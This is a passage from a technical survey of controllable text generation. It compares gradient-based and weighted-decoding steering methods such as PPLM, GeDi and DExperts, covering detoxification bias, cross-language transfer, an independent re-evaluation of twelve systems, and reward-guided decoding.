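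Their remedy is to let the classifier read GPT-2's hidden vectors instead of the words, since GPT-2 has already learned from a wide range of text. Doing this for every candidate token would take a separate GPT-2 pass for each one. Gemini therefore trains two classifiers together. The slower one, Mₙ, reads the hidden vector hᵢ after token xᵢ. The faster one, M_f, reads the previous hidden vector and the embedding e(xᵢ) of the new token, and learns to reproduce the slower one's output. For a text of T tokens, it minimises

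[1 / (T − 1)] · Σᵢ (Mₙ(hᵢ) − M_f(hᵢ₋₁, e(xᵢ)))²

where the sum runs from the second token to the last. Only the faster classifier works during generation, so GPT-2 needs just one pass per token.

The scores for "The food is awful but the service is nice" show the effect. A comparison classifier that read only the words put the probability of positive sentiment at 0.047 after "awful" and 0.002 at the end of the sentence. Gemini's estimate fell to 0.171 and then recovered to 0.581. For "The Italian athlete attended the World War in 1940", the comparison classifier kept the probability of sports at 0.999, apparently because it had learned to treat "athlete" as decisive, while Gemini's estimate fell to 0.240.

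The two classifiers were about equally accurate on film reviews, at 88.4% and 89.2%. But 75.3% of Gemini's texts were both fluent and clearly of the intended sentiment by automatic measures, compared with 34.8% for the other classifier. Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that reducing the mismatch caused the improvement.

In another test, they trained the faster classifier directly on the labels instead of having it learn from the slower one. It still read GPT-2's hidden vectors, and its accuracy on film reviews rose to 92.8%, but only 31.5% of the steered texts met the same standard. So the hidden vectors alone can't explain Gemini's results on sentiment, and learning from the slower classifier must matter too. The test also shows that a classifier can become more accurate on its own test set while steering text less well.

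PPLM's classifier already reads GPT-2's hidden vectors, so it has part of this protection. Dathathri and colleagues trained the classifier on sentences from film reviews and used it with openings such as "The potato" and "The painting". For the opening "The chicken", steering towards positive sentiment produced a description of moist, perfectly cooked meat, while steering towards negative sentiment produced a report on chickenpox and flu. Neither continuation was about films, and human raters often recognised the intended sentiment in the ratings reported earlier, so the classifier had evidently learned something about sentiment that applies beyond films.

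### How detoxification penalises dialects and identities

In toxicity datasets, African-American English and mentions of minorities are accidentally correlated with the toxic label, which is a well-documented problem. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and that many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately often in text labelled toxic. Avoiding the dialect or the group altogether can then lower the attribute model's toxicity score.

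"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" tested PPLM, GeDi and fine-tuning on non-toxic text, all with GPT-2 Medium and the same dataset of online comments. The researchers measured each steered model's perplexity on existing tweets, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. One set contained harmless tweets in African-American English, and a second contained the same tweets reworded in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Because the content matched, a larger increase in perplexity on the first set suggests that the dialect is the cause. A third set contained tweets that mentioned minority identities.

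All three methods raised perplexity more on African-American English and on identity mentions than on the reworded tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, where the average probability of a token fell to about a quarter of its former value. Part of the general increase probably comes from the difference between website comments and tweets.

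Stronger control made the bias much worse. Unsteered GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on the reworded tweets, and this ratio grew to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues raised GeDi's exponent. A large exponent can greatly amplify a small bias. If an attribute model gave an ordinary dialect spelling a score of 0.4 and the standard spelling 0.6, an exponent of 0.3 would give the standard spelling an advantage of only 1.13 to 1. With an exponent of 30, GeDi's usual setting for sentiment, the advantage would be about 190,000 to 1.

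The effect also appeared in generated text. Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of unsteered GPT-2. All the detoxified models were worse at staying on topic after prompts in African-American English. The crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text for topicality half as often after these prompts as after White-aligned ones.

Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to the labels, not to any one technique. Their results don't show whether gradient-based control is worse than weighted decoding. They measured GeDi's perplexity with an exponent of 0.3 because the default of 30 gave almost infinite values, so the methods probably operated at unequal control strengths.

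Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar effect with a different intervention. They removed documents with high toxicity scores from the training data and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. The filtering made the model worse at predicting text of every kind, especially text about women, text about ethnic minorities and tweets in African-American English. They didn't measure these gaps for PPLM.

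They also warn that a small gap doesn't prove that a method is unbiased. Suppose a filter accepts every possible text with probability at least ε. Filtering can then reduce a text's probability to no less than ε times its original value, so for a text of n tokens, the average loss per token rises by at most

−(1 / n) · ln ε

If n = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.046, so a filter could reject 99% of all texts about female actors and increase perplexity by less than 5%. A large difference in perplexity, like those Xu and colleagues found, is evidence of bias, but a small difference does not rule it out.

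### What separate classifiers and people find

When generation exploits an attribute model's errors, the problem can't be detected from that model's own score. Weighted decoding can exploit these errors even without gradients. Suppose the correct score for each of 200 candidate tokens is 0.5, and the classifier's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 200 scores will then average about 0.77, so a method that favours high scores will favour tokens whose scores are too high.

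Evaluating control with a separate classifier helps only if that classifier doesn't make the same mistakes as the one guiding generation. Krause and colleagues recommend training the two on different parts of the data, because otherwise both could learn the same accidental cues and the evaluation could overestimate control. Even with this split, both could still learn accidental cues that occur throughout the dataset.

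Dathathri and colleagues evaluated PPLM with a separate classifier trained on IMDb reviews, a different dataset from the one used to train PPLM's own classifier. The separate classifier detected the intended sentiment in 52.2% of texts without steering, 64.4% with gradients alone and 78.8% with gradients and ranking. Human judges also found the intended sentiment more often in PPLM's texts. If PPLM had only exploited errors in its own classifier, neither the separate classifier's scores nor the human ratings should have improved.

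The same evaluator was less reliable for CTRL, which it scored at 96.6%, while people scored it at 76.7%. CTRL's sentiment codes come from product reviews, and a classifier trained on reviews may recognise sentiment more easily in review-like text. Overfitting to a corpus can therefore raise a method's automatic score.

Liu, Wang and colleagues evaluated sentiment with a BERT model trained on the same film reviews as several of the guides. GeDi scored 95.2% on this test and PPLM 63.9%, but human judges rated the two methods' control almost equally, at 3.67 and 3.66 out of 5. GeDi's texts were often incoherent, which may have made their sentiment harder for people to recognise. Shared training data could also have inflated GeDi's automatic score.

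That can't be the whole explanation for GeDi's good scores. In the book experiment, Krause and colleagues used an evaluator trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which also supplied PPLM's training data. Any shared cues should have favoured PPLM, yet GeDi scored 96–100% and PPLM 62–78%. People also judged GeDi's control to be as strong or stronger, but the gap was smaller.

For toxicity, human ratings and automatic scores disagree more as the scores improve. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate text from models detoxified by PPLM, by filtering the training data, by filtering the output and by combinations of these. On average, the methods reduced toxicity according to both the human ratings and the Perspective API scores. But after strong detoxification, people judged most of the texts that still scored high for toxicity to be harmless. Of the texts that scored above 0.5 after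 the strictest data filtering, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

Perspective was built for online comments, so it is outside its training domain when it scores text from a language model. Evaluators often cut a continuation after 20 tokens, and a cut in the middle of a word can leave a fragment that looks like an insult. Even after the strictest filter had removed toxic documents from the language model's training data, Perspective still scored more continuations as toxic after tweets in African-American English than after tweets in White-aligned English, although human ratings showed similar levels for both. Lowering the automatic score further may therefore only make the model avoid more harmless subjects.

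### Gradient guidance across languages and domains

Liu and Niehues (2023), in *How Transferable are Attribute Controllers on Pretrained Multilingual Translation Models?*, compared gradient-based control with fine-tuning on very small datasets. They adapted PPLM's method to NLLB-200, a translation model that covers 200 languages. For formality, they used about 400 sentences per language and formality level, translated from English into German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Italian.

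In these five languages, fine-tuning was clearly better, achieving the requested formality in 95.9% to 100% of cases. The results of gradient guidance depended on which level of formality the base model already tended to produce. NLLB-200 produced formal Italian only 3.2% of the time. Guidance raised this to 18.7%, while fine-tuning raised it to 98.6%.

The results changed when Liu and Niehues requested languages absent from the formality data. The table shows accuracy averaged over formal and informal requests. Without steering, this average is 50%. The other model is a Transformer they trained from scratch on far fewer languages.

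| New language | Gradients, NLLB-200 | Fine-tuning, NLLB-200 | Gradients, other model | Fine-tuning, other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 82.4% | 75.3% | 68.4% | 88.9% |
| Russian | 82.8% | 89.7% | 76.6% | 78.7% |
| Korean | 64.4% | 57.4% | 62.1% | 58.4% |

Across nine comparisons per model, including those with controllers trained on German or Spanish alone, gradient guidance won seven on NLLB-200 but only three on the other model, all for Korean. Its advantage in new languages therefore seems to depend on whether the model's hidden vectors represent formality similarly across languages. The fine-tuned models could still translate into the new languages, which surprised Liu and Niehues because earlier research had found that fine-tuning made models forget such abilities.

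They also trained both methods directly on 400 Korean sentences. With NLLB-200, fine-tuning's score rose from 57.4% to 86.5%, but gradient guidance's rose only from 64.4% to 66.5%. Since guidance improved so little even with Korean labels, overfitting to European languages explains little of its weakness in Korean.

A second experiment trained the methods to control grammatical gender on 194 artificial sentences of up to seven words, translated from English into Spanish, and then tested them on translating TED talks. Fine-tuning produced the correct feminine forms in 90.2% of cases, compared with 75.0% for gradient guidance and 58.8% without steering. But fine-tuning reduced translation quality from 84.9 to 84.0 on COMET, a learned quality measure, while guidance caused no significant loss.

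Liu and Niehues also combined the two methods, and the combination gave the best control for most of the new languages. They left out weighted decoding because, in their view, a controller that works on the output vocabulary can't transfer to a new language. A classifier trained only on German words, for example, has little basis for scoring Korean ones. The study supports gradient-based control over fine-tuning in some unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't compare either method with FUDGE or GeDi.

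### Whether gradient-based control overfits more

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct comparison in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*. They tested PPLM and FUDGE on attribute combinations missing from the training data. If the data contain positive texts by men and women but negative texts only by women, a classifier may learn to treat signs of female authorship as evidence of negative sentiment. It may then give poor guidance when someone requests a negative text in a man's voice.

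The benchmark uses four datasets of reviews. The easiest test leaves one combination of attributes out of training at a time, a harder one leaves out half of them, and the hardest keeps as few as possible while still including every attribute. The table shows the average accuracy over all controlled attributes.

| | PPLM, seen combinations | PPLM, new combinations | FUDGE, seen combinations | FUDGE, new combinations |
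|---|---|---|---|---|
| One combination left out | 41.1% | 40.6% | 59.4% | 42.1% |
| Half left out | 42.3% | 39.6% | 57.2% | 41.5% |
| As few as possible kept | 43.1% | 40.2% | 58.0% | 40.9% |

Over the first two tests, PPLM lost an average of 3.7% of its accuracy on new combinations, and FUDGE lost 28.3%. This is the opposite of what one would expect if gradient-based control overfitted more, but PPLM was much less accurate than FUDGE on the familiar combinations and so had little accuracy to lose. FUDGE still scored slightly higher than PPLM on the new ones. A small drop can mean either that a method generalises well or that it learned little from the training data.

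A direct test would train both methods on the same labelled texts, vary the number of texts, and compare the methods at equal control strength on text from another domain. No such experiment appears to have been published. *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs* (2022) gives the classifiers for PPLM and FUDGE the same amount of data, 200 labelled texts per class. But FUDGE's classifier there is a three-layer recurrent network and PPLM's is a single layer, so a difference in results could come from the classifiers rather than the steering methods. The DExperts test described earlier, with about 650 toxic comments, shows that one form of weighted decoding can work with little data, but PPLM was not trained on the same sample for comparison.

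The claim that gradient-based control overfits small datasets more than weighted decoding therefore remains untested. In the available experiments, PPLM rarely copies its training corpus. In the same experiments, its most consistent weakness outside the training domain is that it changes the text too little.

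## An independent re-evaluation under shared conditions

Almost every comparison so far comes from researchers who were introducing their own method. Lorandi and Belz, of Dublin City University, instead ran 12 existing systems on the same prompts and scored the texts with the same classifiers. Published scores can be hard to compare even when the prompts match. Their 2023 paper, *How to Control Sentiment in Text Generation*, lists 78.8 for PPLM and 66.6 for CAT-PAW on the same prompts, but the first is the share of texts with the requested sentiment and the second is an average probability of positive sentiment.

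### Twelve systems and four sets of prompts

In September 2023, Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics research. They found 110 papers with a new method for controlled text generation. Of these, 44 controlled sentiment, topic or required keywords, and only 10 came with both code and trained models. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the others and added PPLM and CTRL, which most of the papers used as baselines. They also added two instruction-tuned models, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. The resulting 12 systems do not include FUDGE, RAD, COLD or MuCoLa.

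PPLM, BOLT and CAT-PAW use gradients during generation. CAT-PAW can regulate several steering methods, but the settings in the appendix include a gradient step size and three updates per token, so the version tested was evidently the one built on PPLM. GeDi and DExperts use weighted decoding. Prior CTG, Multi CTG and DisCup learn a prefix, a short series of vectors placed before the input to steer the language model. The remaining two systems are CTRL and C-BART, the latter fine-tuned to write sentences around given keywords.

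The prompts were 35 from the PPLM paper, 5,000 sentence openings from web pages, 1,571 items from a story-completion test and 625 captions. Each system generated one text for every combination of prompt and attribute value with each of three random seeds. The averages weight each source by its size, so the web-page prompts account for 69% of a score and the PPLM prompts for 0.5%.

Each system's accuracy is the average of its scores from three classifiers. For sentiment, two of the classifiers were trained on film reviews and one on Yelp reviews. For topics, all three were trained on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. No people rated the texts, which matters for GeDi and PPLM in particular because, in one of the overfitting tests, GeDi scored 31 points higher than PPLM with a classifier, while human judges rated the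 two methods' control almost equally.

Lorandi and Belz ran each system's code as released, with its own base model, text length and sampling. The results therefore show what someone gets from downloading these systems, but they don't isolate how much each steering method contributes.

### Sentiment

Lorandi and Belz measured fluency with perplexity and with SLOR, which compares the probability of a text with the probability its tokens would have without any context:

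SLOR = (1 / n) · [ln p(text) − ln p_u(text)]

Here n is the length of the text and p_u is the product of the tokens' overall frequencies. A higher SLOR is better. Suppose a rare word makes up one in 100,000 tokens, and the context raises its probability to one in 1,000. The word adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the sum, whereas perplexity would penalize the text heavily for it.

| | Base model | Accuracy | SLOR | Dist-2 |
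|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | GPT-2 Medium | 92.6% | 12.0 | 0.39 |
| DisCup | GPT-2 Large | 91.5% | 11.4 | 0.53 |
| GeDi | GPT-2 XL | 91.2% | 11.5 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | | 90.7% | 12.9 | 0.32 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | | 79.8% | 12.7 | 0.33 |
| PPLM | GPT-2 Medium | 73.8% | 12.9 | 0.33 |
| BOLT | GPT-2 Large | 63.6% | 13.2 | 0.43 |
| CAT-PAW | GPT-2 Medium | 61.1% | 10.7 | 0.34 |
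| DExperts | GPT-2 Large | 50.4% | 11.9 | 0.56 |

The ranking of the top systems depends on how the three classifiers' results are combined. By majority vote, GeDi ranks first with 97.4%. Its average is lower because it scored only 81.0% with the Yelp classifier, compared with 95.0% and 97.6% with the other two. The Yelp classifier missed 27% of real positive Yelp reviews, and GeDi's weaker results were on requests for positive text, so the average may understate its control. The classifier comes from the developers of Prior CTG, who used it in their own evaluation.

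DExperts scores 50%, the same as a system with no control. Every prompt appears twice, once with a request for positive text and once for negative, so a system that ignores the request averages 50% whatever its usual tone.

The likely cause is the control strength of α = 0 given in the appendix. At that setting the expert and anti-expert have no effect, so the output is that of unsteered GPT-2 Large. Liu, Sap and colleagues used α = 3.2 and −3.2, and on the same 5,000 web prompts a classifier found the intended sentiment in 94.5% of the texts for positive requests and 96.2% for negative ones. The re-evaluation therefore does not test DExperts, which leaves GeDi as the only weighted decoding method to compare with the three gradient-based methods.

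GeDi's result has independent support. Liu, Sap and colleagues report percentages for the same web prompts that give GeDi an average accuracy of 88.6% over both sentiments, close to the 91.2% here. PPLM averages only 56.8% in their test, far below its 73.8% here, so GeDi was well ahead in both. Part of the gap between PPLM's two scores may come from the prompt format. Lorandi and Belz put the attribute's name in front of PPLM's prompt, and GPT-2 may respond to a word like "positive" without any gradients. They didn't run unsteered GPT-2 with the same label, so the label's effect is unknown. The two tests also used different sizes of GPT-2, and Liu, Sap and colleagues had to retrain PPLM's classifier for the larger one.

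PPLM's text was more fluent than GeDi's by both measures, with a perplexity of 29.9 against 98.9. But PPLM sampled from the 10 most probable tokens, while GeDi sampled from 50 and used a repetition penalty, which probably also made its text more diverse. The study did not separate the effects of these choices from the effect of steering.

Perplexity failed as a measure for the instruction-tuned models. Falcon's texts had an average perplexity of 1,911, although their SLOR was among the best. Without these models, perplexity and SLOR rank the systems almost identically.

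Llama 2 nearly matched the best specialised systems from a one-sentence instruction. Adding two examples to the prompt lowered its accuracy to 82.1% and Falcon's to 65.8%. Lorandi and Belz conclude that examples don't help with this task, but a more likely explanation is that these examples were poorly chosen. For the web prompts, the example text for "positive" was a sentence about the cooling of the moon's interior, and for "negative" it was a sentence about the size of a test sail. Neither expresses any sentiment, so a model that imitated them would write neutral text. Llama 2 and Falcon also date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models.

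### Topics and joint control

| | Topics tested | Accuracy | SLOR | Dist-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | All four | 84.3% | 11.1 | 0.48 |
| GeDi | All four | 84.0% | 11.5 | 0.62 |
| PPLM | Science and technology | 72.1% | 13.1 | 0.36 |
| CAT-PAW | Science and technology | 62.0% | 13.0 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | All four | 55.6% | 13.4 | 0.32 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | All four | 45.9% | 12.8 | 0.33 |
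| CTRL | All except world news | 40.6% | 15.0 | 0.04 |

PPLM ranked third, but it was scored on only one of the four categories, science and technology. Its word lists for science, computers and space fit that category, and it has none for the other three. Science and technology was also the easiest category for the systems overall. In the original PPLM study, Dathathri and colleagues found that unsteered GPT-2 wrote about science in 24.4% of its texts, more than about any of the other six topics. A system that ignores the requested category scores 25% on average across all four, but its score on a single category depends on how often the classifiers assign its texts to that category. PPLM's 72.1% therefore has no known baseline and can't be compared with GeDi's 84.0%.

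The top two systems also had the advantage of learning their topics from AG News, the same collection used to train all three classifiers. World news and business were the hardest categories for every other system. This is easy to understand in Llama's case, since an instruction to write a text with a "World" topic doesn't make clear that the classifiers' label means international news. The test therefore partly measures familiarity with AG News categories.

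CTRL had the highest SLOR but almost no diversity, so repetitive text again scored as fluent. Its nearest label for sports was "Fitness", which probably lowered its accuracy.

For joint control, each text had to show both a requested sentiment and a requested topic. Earlier papers usually averaged the two accuracies, but Lorandi and Belz also counted how many texts satisfied both requests. The last column gives the product of the two accuracies, which is the share of texts expected to satisfy both requests if success on one is independent of success on the other.

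| | Sentiment | Topic | Both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 51.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 87.6% | 55.7% | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 67.9% | 40.7% | 29.3% | 27.6% |
| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The paper calls PPLM the best system, but Prior CTG scores slightly higher in its table. The usual average of sentiment and topic accuracy would give PPLM 73.2%, although barely half its texts met both requests. Most of its success comes from the topic, presumably science and technology again. With the same topic accuracy and no control over sentiment, about 43% of its texts would still have met both requests. PPLM's text was more varied than Prior CTG's, with a Dist-2 of 0.33 against 0.18, and slightly more fluent, with a SLOR of 12.7 against 12.4.

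Multi CTG also scored exactly at chance, which is 12.5% because every text falls into one of eight combinations of sentiment and topic. The method itself can't be at fault, because it worked in an earlier study by the same researchers. Lorandi and Belz (2024), in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, ran the developers' code on the PPLM prompts and obtained 84.9% for sentiment and 84.5% for topics.

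### Time and memory

| | Seconds per text, sentiment | Seconds per text, topic | Maximum length in tokens | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 37.42 | 11.71 | 50 | 1.5 GB |
| BOLT | 22.80 | | 50 | 3.7 GB |
| CAT-PAW | 14.69 | 12.09 | 50 | 3 GB |
| GeDi | 2.84 | 3.15 | 100 | 9.4 GB |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 1.91 | 1.92 | 100 | 137.9 GB |
| DisCup | 0.50 | | 20 | 5 GB |
| Prior CTG | 0.35 | 0.31 | 50 | 6.6 GB |
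| DExperts | 0.19 | | 20 | 9.2 GB |

PPLM took 13 times as long as GeDi for sentiment, even though its base model has less than a quarter as many parameters as GeDi's. At these speeds, generating the 43,386 texts of the sentiment test on one GPU would take about 19 days with PPLM, 34 hours with GeDi and 4 hours with Prior CTG. Llama 2, which has about 200 times as many parameters as PPLM's base model, took about a twentieth as long as PPLM per text, although it ran on a faster GPU.

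The factor of 13 probably understates the difference between the methods, because GeDi had the larger base model and could generate longer texts. Liu, Sap and colleagues timed both methods on GPT-2 Large, using the same GPU and texts of at most 20 tokens. PPLM took 25.39 seconds per text, about 92 times as long as GeDi's 0.276 seconds.

The appendix probably swaps the labels on PPLM's sentiment and topic settings. It lists three updates per token for sentiment and ten for topics, but sentiment took 3.2 times as long in this re-evaluation, and Dathathri and colleagues had used ten updates for sentiment and three for topics. The appendix gives a maximum length of 50 tokens only with the topic settings.

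Each memory figure is the total size of the stored models. GeDi's 9.4 GB consists of 6.4 GB for GPT-2 XL and 1.5 GB for each of two guiding models, one for sentiment and one for topics, although a single task needs only one of them. PPLM would also need 6.4 GB to steer GPT-2 XL, plus memory for the intermediate results of its backward passes, which the figures leave out. The large gap between the two methods in the table therefore comes mostly from their different base models.

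BOLT was slowest on the keyword task, at 289 seconds per text, so Lorandi and Belz tested it only on the 35 PPLM prompts. It used at least one of the four required words in 99.0% of its texts but all four in 26.7%. C-BART included all four in every text and took 0.05 seconds per text.

### How well the published scores held up

Eight of the results have a published counterpart on the same prompts.

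| | Prompts | Published | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | PPLM | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | PPLM | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DisCup, sentiment | Web pages | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| DExperts, sentiment | Web pages | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| BOLT, sentiment | PPLM | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM, sentiment | PPLM | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | PPLM | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | PPLM | 49.1% | 76.5% |

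The correlation between the two columns is only 0.31, which is not statistically significant. Lorandi and Belz take this as evidence that published scores may seriously misrepresent what the systems can do.

The low correlation depends heavily on DExperts. Without it, the correlation among the other seven pairs rises to 0.74, just short of significance at the 5% level. Other rows also compare results obtained under different conditions. CAT-PAW's topic score probably rose partly because of the restriction to science and technology. PPLM's published 78.8% comes from the version that generates several passages and keeps the best, while the re-evaluation drew one text per prompt. A single passage scored 64.4% in the original test, so PPLM improved by about 18 points rather than 3. The attribute name in the prompt may also explain some of that improvement.

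In the 2024 reproduction, Lorandi and Belz used the original code, prompts and classifiers for Prior CTG and Multi CTG and got scores close to the originals. The version of Prior CTG that had scored 99.7% on sentiment and 97.8% on topics now scored 99.3% and 98.2%, and all 31 pairwise rankings of the systems stayed the same. Because the code still worked, the fall of about eight points in the later study probably came from its different classifiers and settings.

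Even that reproduction required some guesswork. The paper on Prior CTG says toxicity was measured with Google's Perspective API, but the code its developers released used a different classifier, whose results were also closer to the published numbers. Lorandi and Belz released their code, texts and settings with the re-evaluation. Readers can find the setting of zero that switched DExperts off only because they listed every setting.

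## Tests on instruction-tuned models

Most of the experiments so far used GPT-2 or similar models, which only continue a text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on requests paired with suitable answers, so a user can ask it for a cheerful or polite text. Steering then has to work better than a one-sentence prompt. When Lorandi and Belz tested sentiment control, Llama 2 prompted this way came close to the best specialised systems.

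### Prompting against decoding methods

*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* introduced the first broad test, ConGenBench, in 2024. ConGenBench has 17 sets of writing tasks and 18 datasets for training attribute classifiers. The main experiment used part of it to compare prompting with FUDGE, DExperts, Air-Decoding and NeuroLogic A\*esque. NeuroLogic A\*esque extends each candidate token with the model's most probable continuation and scores the result, so it doesn't need a classifier for unfinished text.

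Three crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 10 for the attribute and for fluency. Each task had 50 prompts, except the topic task, which had 20. The table shows attribute ratings for the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. The human texts all came from one of the researchers.

| | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |
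| Instruction only | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Instruction and two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 |
| NeuroLogic A\*esque | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| DExperts | | | 7.20 | 6.91 | 6.84 |
| No steering | | | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 |

A plain instruction did better than every decoding method on all five tasks, usually by about half a point. On sensational writing, FUDGE came within 0.02 points, but the unsteered model scored almost as high.

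FUDGE still worked on Mistral after instruction tuning, scoring 7.35 for avoiding toxicity, compared with 7.38 on the version without tuning. On the untuned version, it improved on unsteered text by 0.9 points. But instruction tuning gave users a simpler and better alternative, which was to instruct the model directly. The experiment did not combine FUDGE with instructions, so it does not show whether FUDGE could improve the output of a model that has already received a good instruction.

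Some rankings from GPT-2 did not hold on other models. In a test by Air-Decoding's developers, the method clearly beat GeDi on GPT-2 Medium. But on Mistral without instruction tuning, its texts were rated less positive than unsteered ones (7.02 against 7.26) and much less fluent (6.63 against 7.60).

Both approaches struggled with counting. When asked for at most ten words, the instructed model complied in 78% of cases and NeuroLogic A\*esque in 8%. For exactly ten words, the rates fell to 14% for the instructed model and rose only to 9% for NeuroLogic A\*esque. Neither ever wrote a text with exactly one noun. NeuroLogic A\*esque was better at producing exactly two sentences, succeeding in 100% of cases compared with 92% for the instructed model. Current models are far stronger than Mistral 7B, so they may be better at counting.

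The benchmark also proposes a way to avoid training a classifier on one kind of text and then using it to score another. The model to be steered writes continuations of the intended prompts, a capable language model labels them from a description of the attribute, and the classifier is trained on the labelled text. This allows steering without an existing dataset, for example towards the style of a British rapper. The experiment included no gradient-based method, so its results don't extend to PPLM.

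### Word statistics as a logit bonus

Two papers from 2026 return to the simplest form of weighted decoding, a bonus for single tokens, and reach opposite conclusions.

An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, introduce SWAI, which replaces hand-written word lists with counts from labelled texts. Each token v gets the score

z(v) = (log-odds of v in target texts − log-odds of v in other texts) / standard error

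The standard error keeps rare tokens from getting high scores by chance. At each step, SWAI takes the model's most probable candidates and adds a constant δ to the logits of the few with the highest z(v). The best value for reading level was δ = 1.5, which makes a boosted token about 4.5 times as likely relative to the tokens left unchanged.

The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o judging whether each text had the requested level. Both attributes have three levels.

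| | Reading level | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.1% | 56.7% |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 22.1% |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 68.8% |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 77.2% |

These figures don't contradict ConGenBench, because An and colleagues used Llama models without instruction tuning. Such models haven't been trained to follow requests like "write for beginners", so prompting is a weak baseline in their tests. With DExperts, the judged reading level showed no relation to the requested level, perhaps because a contrast between two models doesn't suit an attribute with three levels.

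Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, found the approach much more fragile. The test steered TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, towards the style of *Don Quixote*, news headlines or scientific abstracts. An n-gram model counts which tokens follow each sequence of n − 1 tokens in these texts, and the method adds the logarithms of its probabilities to the logits:

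new logit = logit + λ · Σₙ wₙ · log Pₙ(token | preceding tokens)

*Don Quixote* with λ = 0.1 was the only combination of text and control strength that improved the style. It lowered perplexity under the n-gram model, where lower means closer to the target style, by 24.7%. Prompting the model to write in the style of Cervantes lowered it by 76.7%. Fluency collapsed for all three styles when λ was near 1.

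The formula may explain much of this failure. It adds log-probabilities, which are never positive, only to the logits of tokens in the n-gram tables, so it lowers the logits of tokens the corpus contains and leaves the others unchanged. At λ = 1, for example, the trigram term lowers the logit of a token that follows the last two tokens half the time in *Don Quixote* by 0.6 · ln 2, or 0.42, but does not change the logit of a token that never occurs in the book. Consistent with this explanation, the share of generated tokens found among the corpus's common words fell from 83% to 45% as λ rose to 0.9 for news. The experiment therefore shows the limits of this formula more than the limits of logit control.

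Ahmed also fine-tuned TinyLlama on headlines with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Style perplexity fell by 93.3%, and perplexity under the original model fell by 96.8%, from 43.4 to about 1.4. A perplexity so close to 1 means almost every token was predictable. This often indicates repetition, so the low perplexity is weak evidence of good writing.

### From attributes to rewards

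Developers of chat models often want qualities such as helpfulness, which no word list captures. They train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, by minimising

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The usual next step is to fine-tune the language model to produce outputs with high rewards. Reward-guided decoding skips this step and uses the reward model during generation.

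Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, score each of the model's k most probable tokens v by

log p(v | text so far) + w · r(text so far, v)

and take the token with the highest score. This is close to RAD, but the reward model is an ordinary one that has learned only from complete answers. In their main test, the base model was LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on the preferred answers from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, the average reward was 19.6% higher than without guidance.

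The same reward model both steered the text and measured this gain. The results were less clear when GPT-4 served as an independent judge. ARGS won or tied 64.3% of comparisons against unguided greedy decoding and 54.3% against top-k sampling. It therefore lost 45.7% of the time to top-k sampling, and won more often than it lost only if fewer than about 9% of those comparisons were ties.

With ARGS, Meta's OPT-2.7B took 1.9 times as long to generate text and achieved a 6.8% higher reward. On the smaller OPT-1.3B, ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98, compared with 5.88 for PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method.

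When Khanov and colleagues raised the guidance weight w, the reward increased up to a point and then fell, and the answers became less relevant to the prompt. They suspect that a large weight favours tokens that bring an immediate reward, even if those tokens make the whole answer worse.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) identifies a more basic problem. The training loss contains only the rewards of complete answers, so it doesn't determine how the model should score unfinished ones. The paper proves that the scores of partial answers can therefore be arbitrary. For example, two reward models could both give 3 to a good answer and 0 to a bad one, while one gives the good answer's opening words 10 and the other gives them −10. Both models would have the same training loss. Real networks generalise from complete to partial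 text, so their scores won't be random, but the training does nothing to make them correct.

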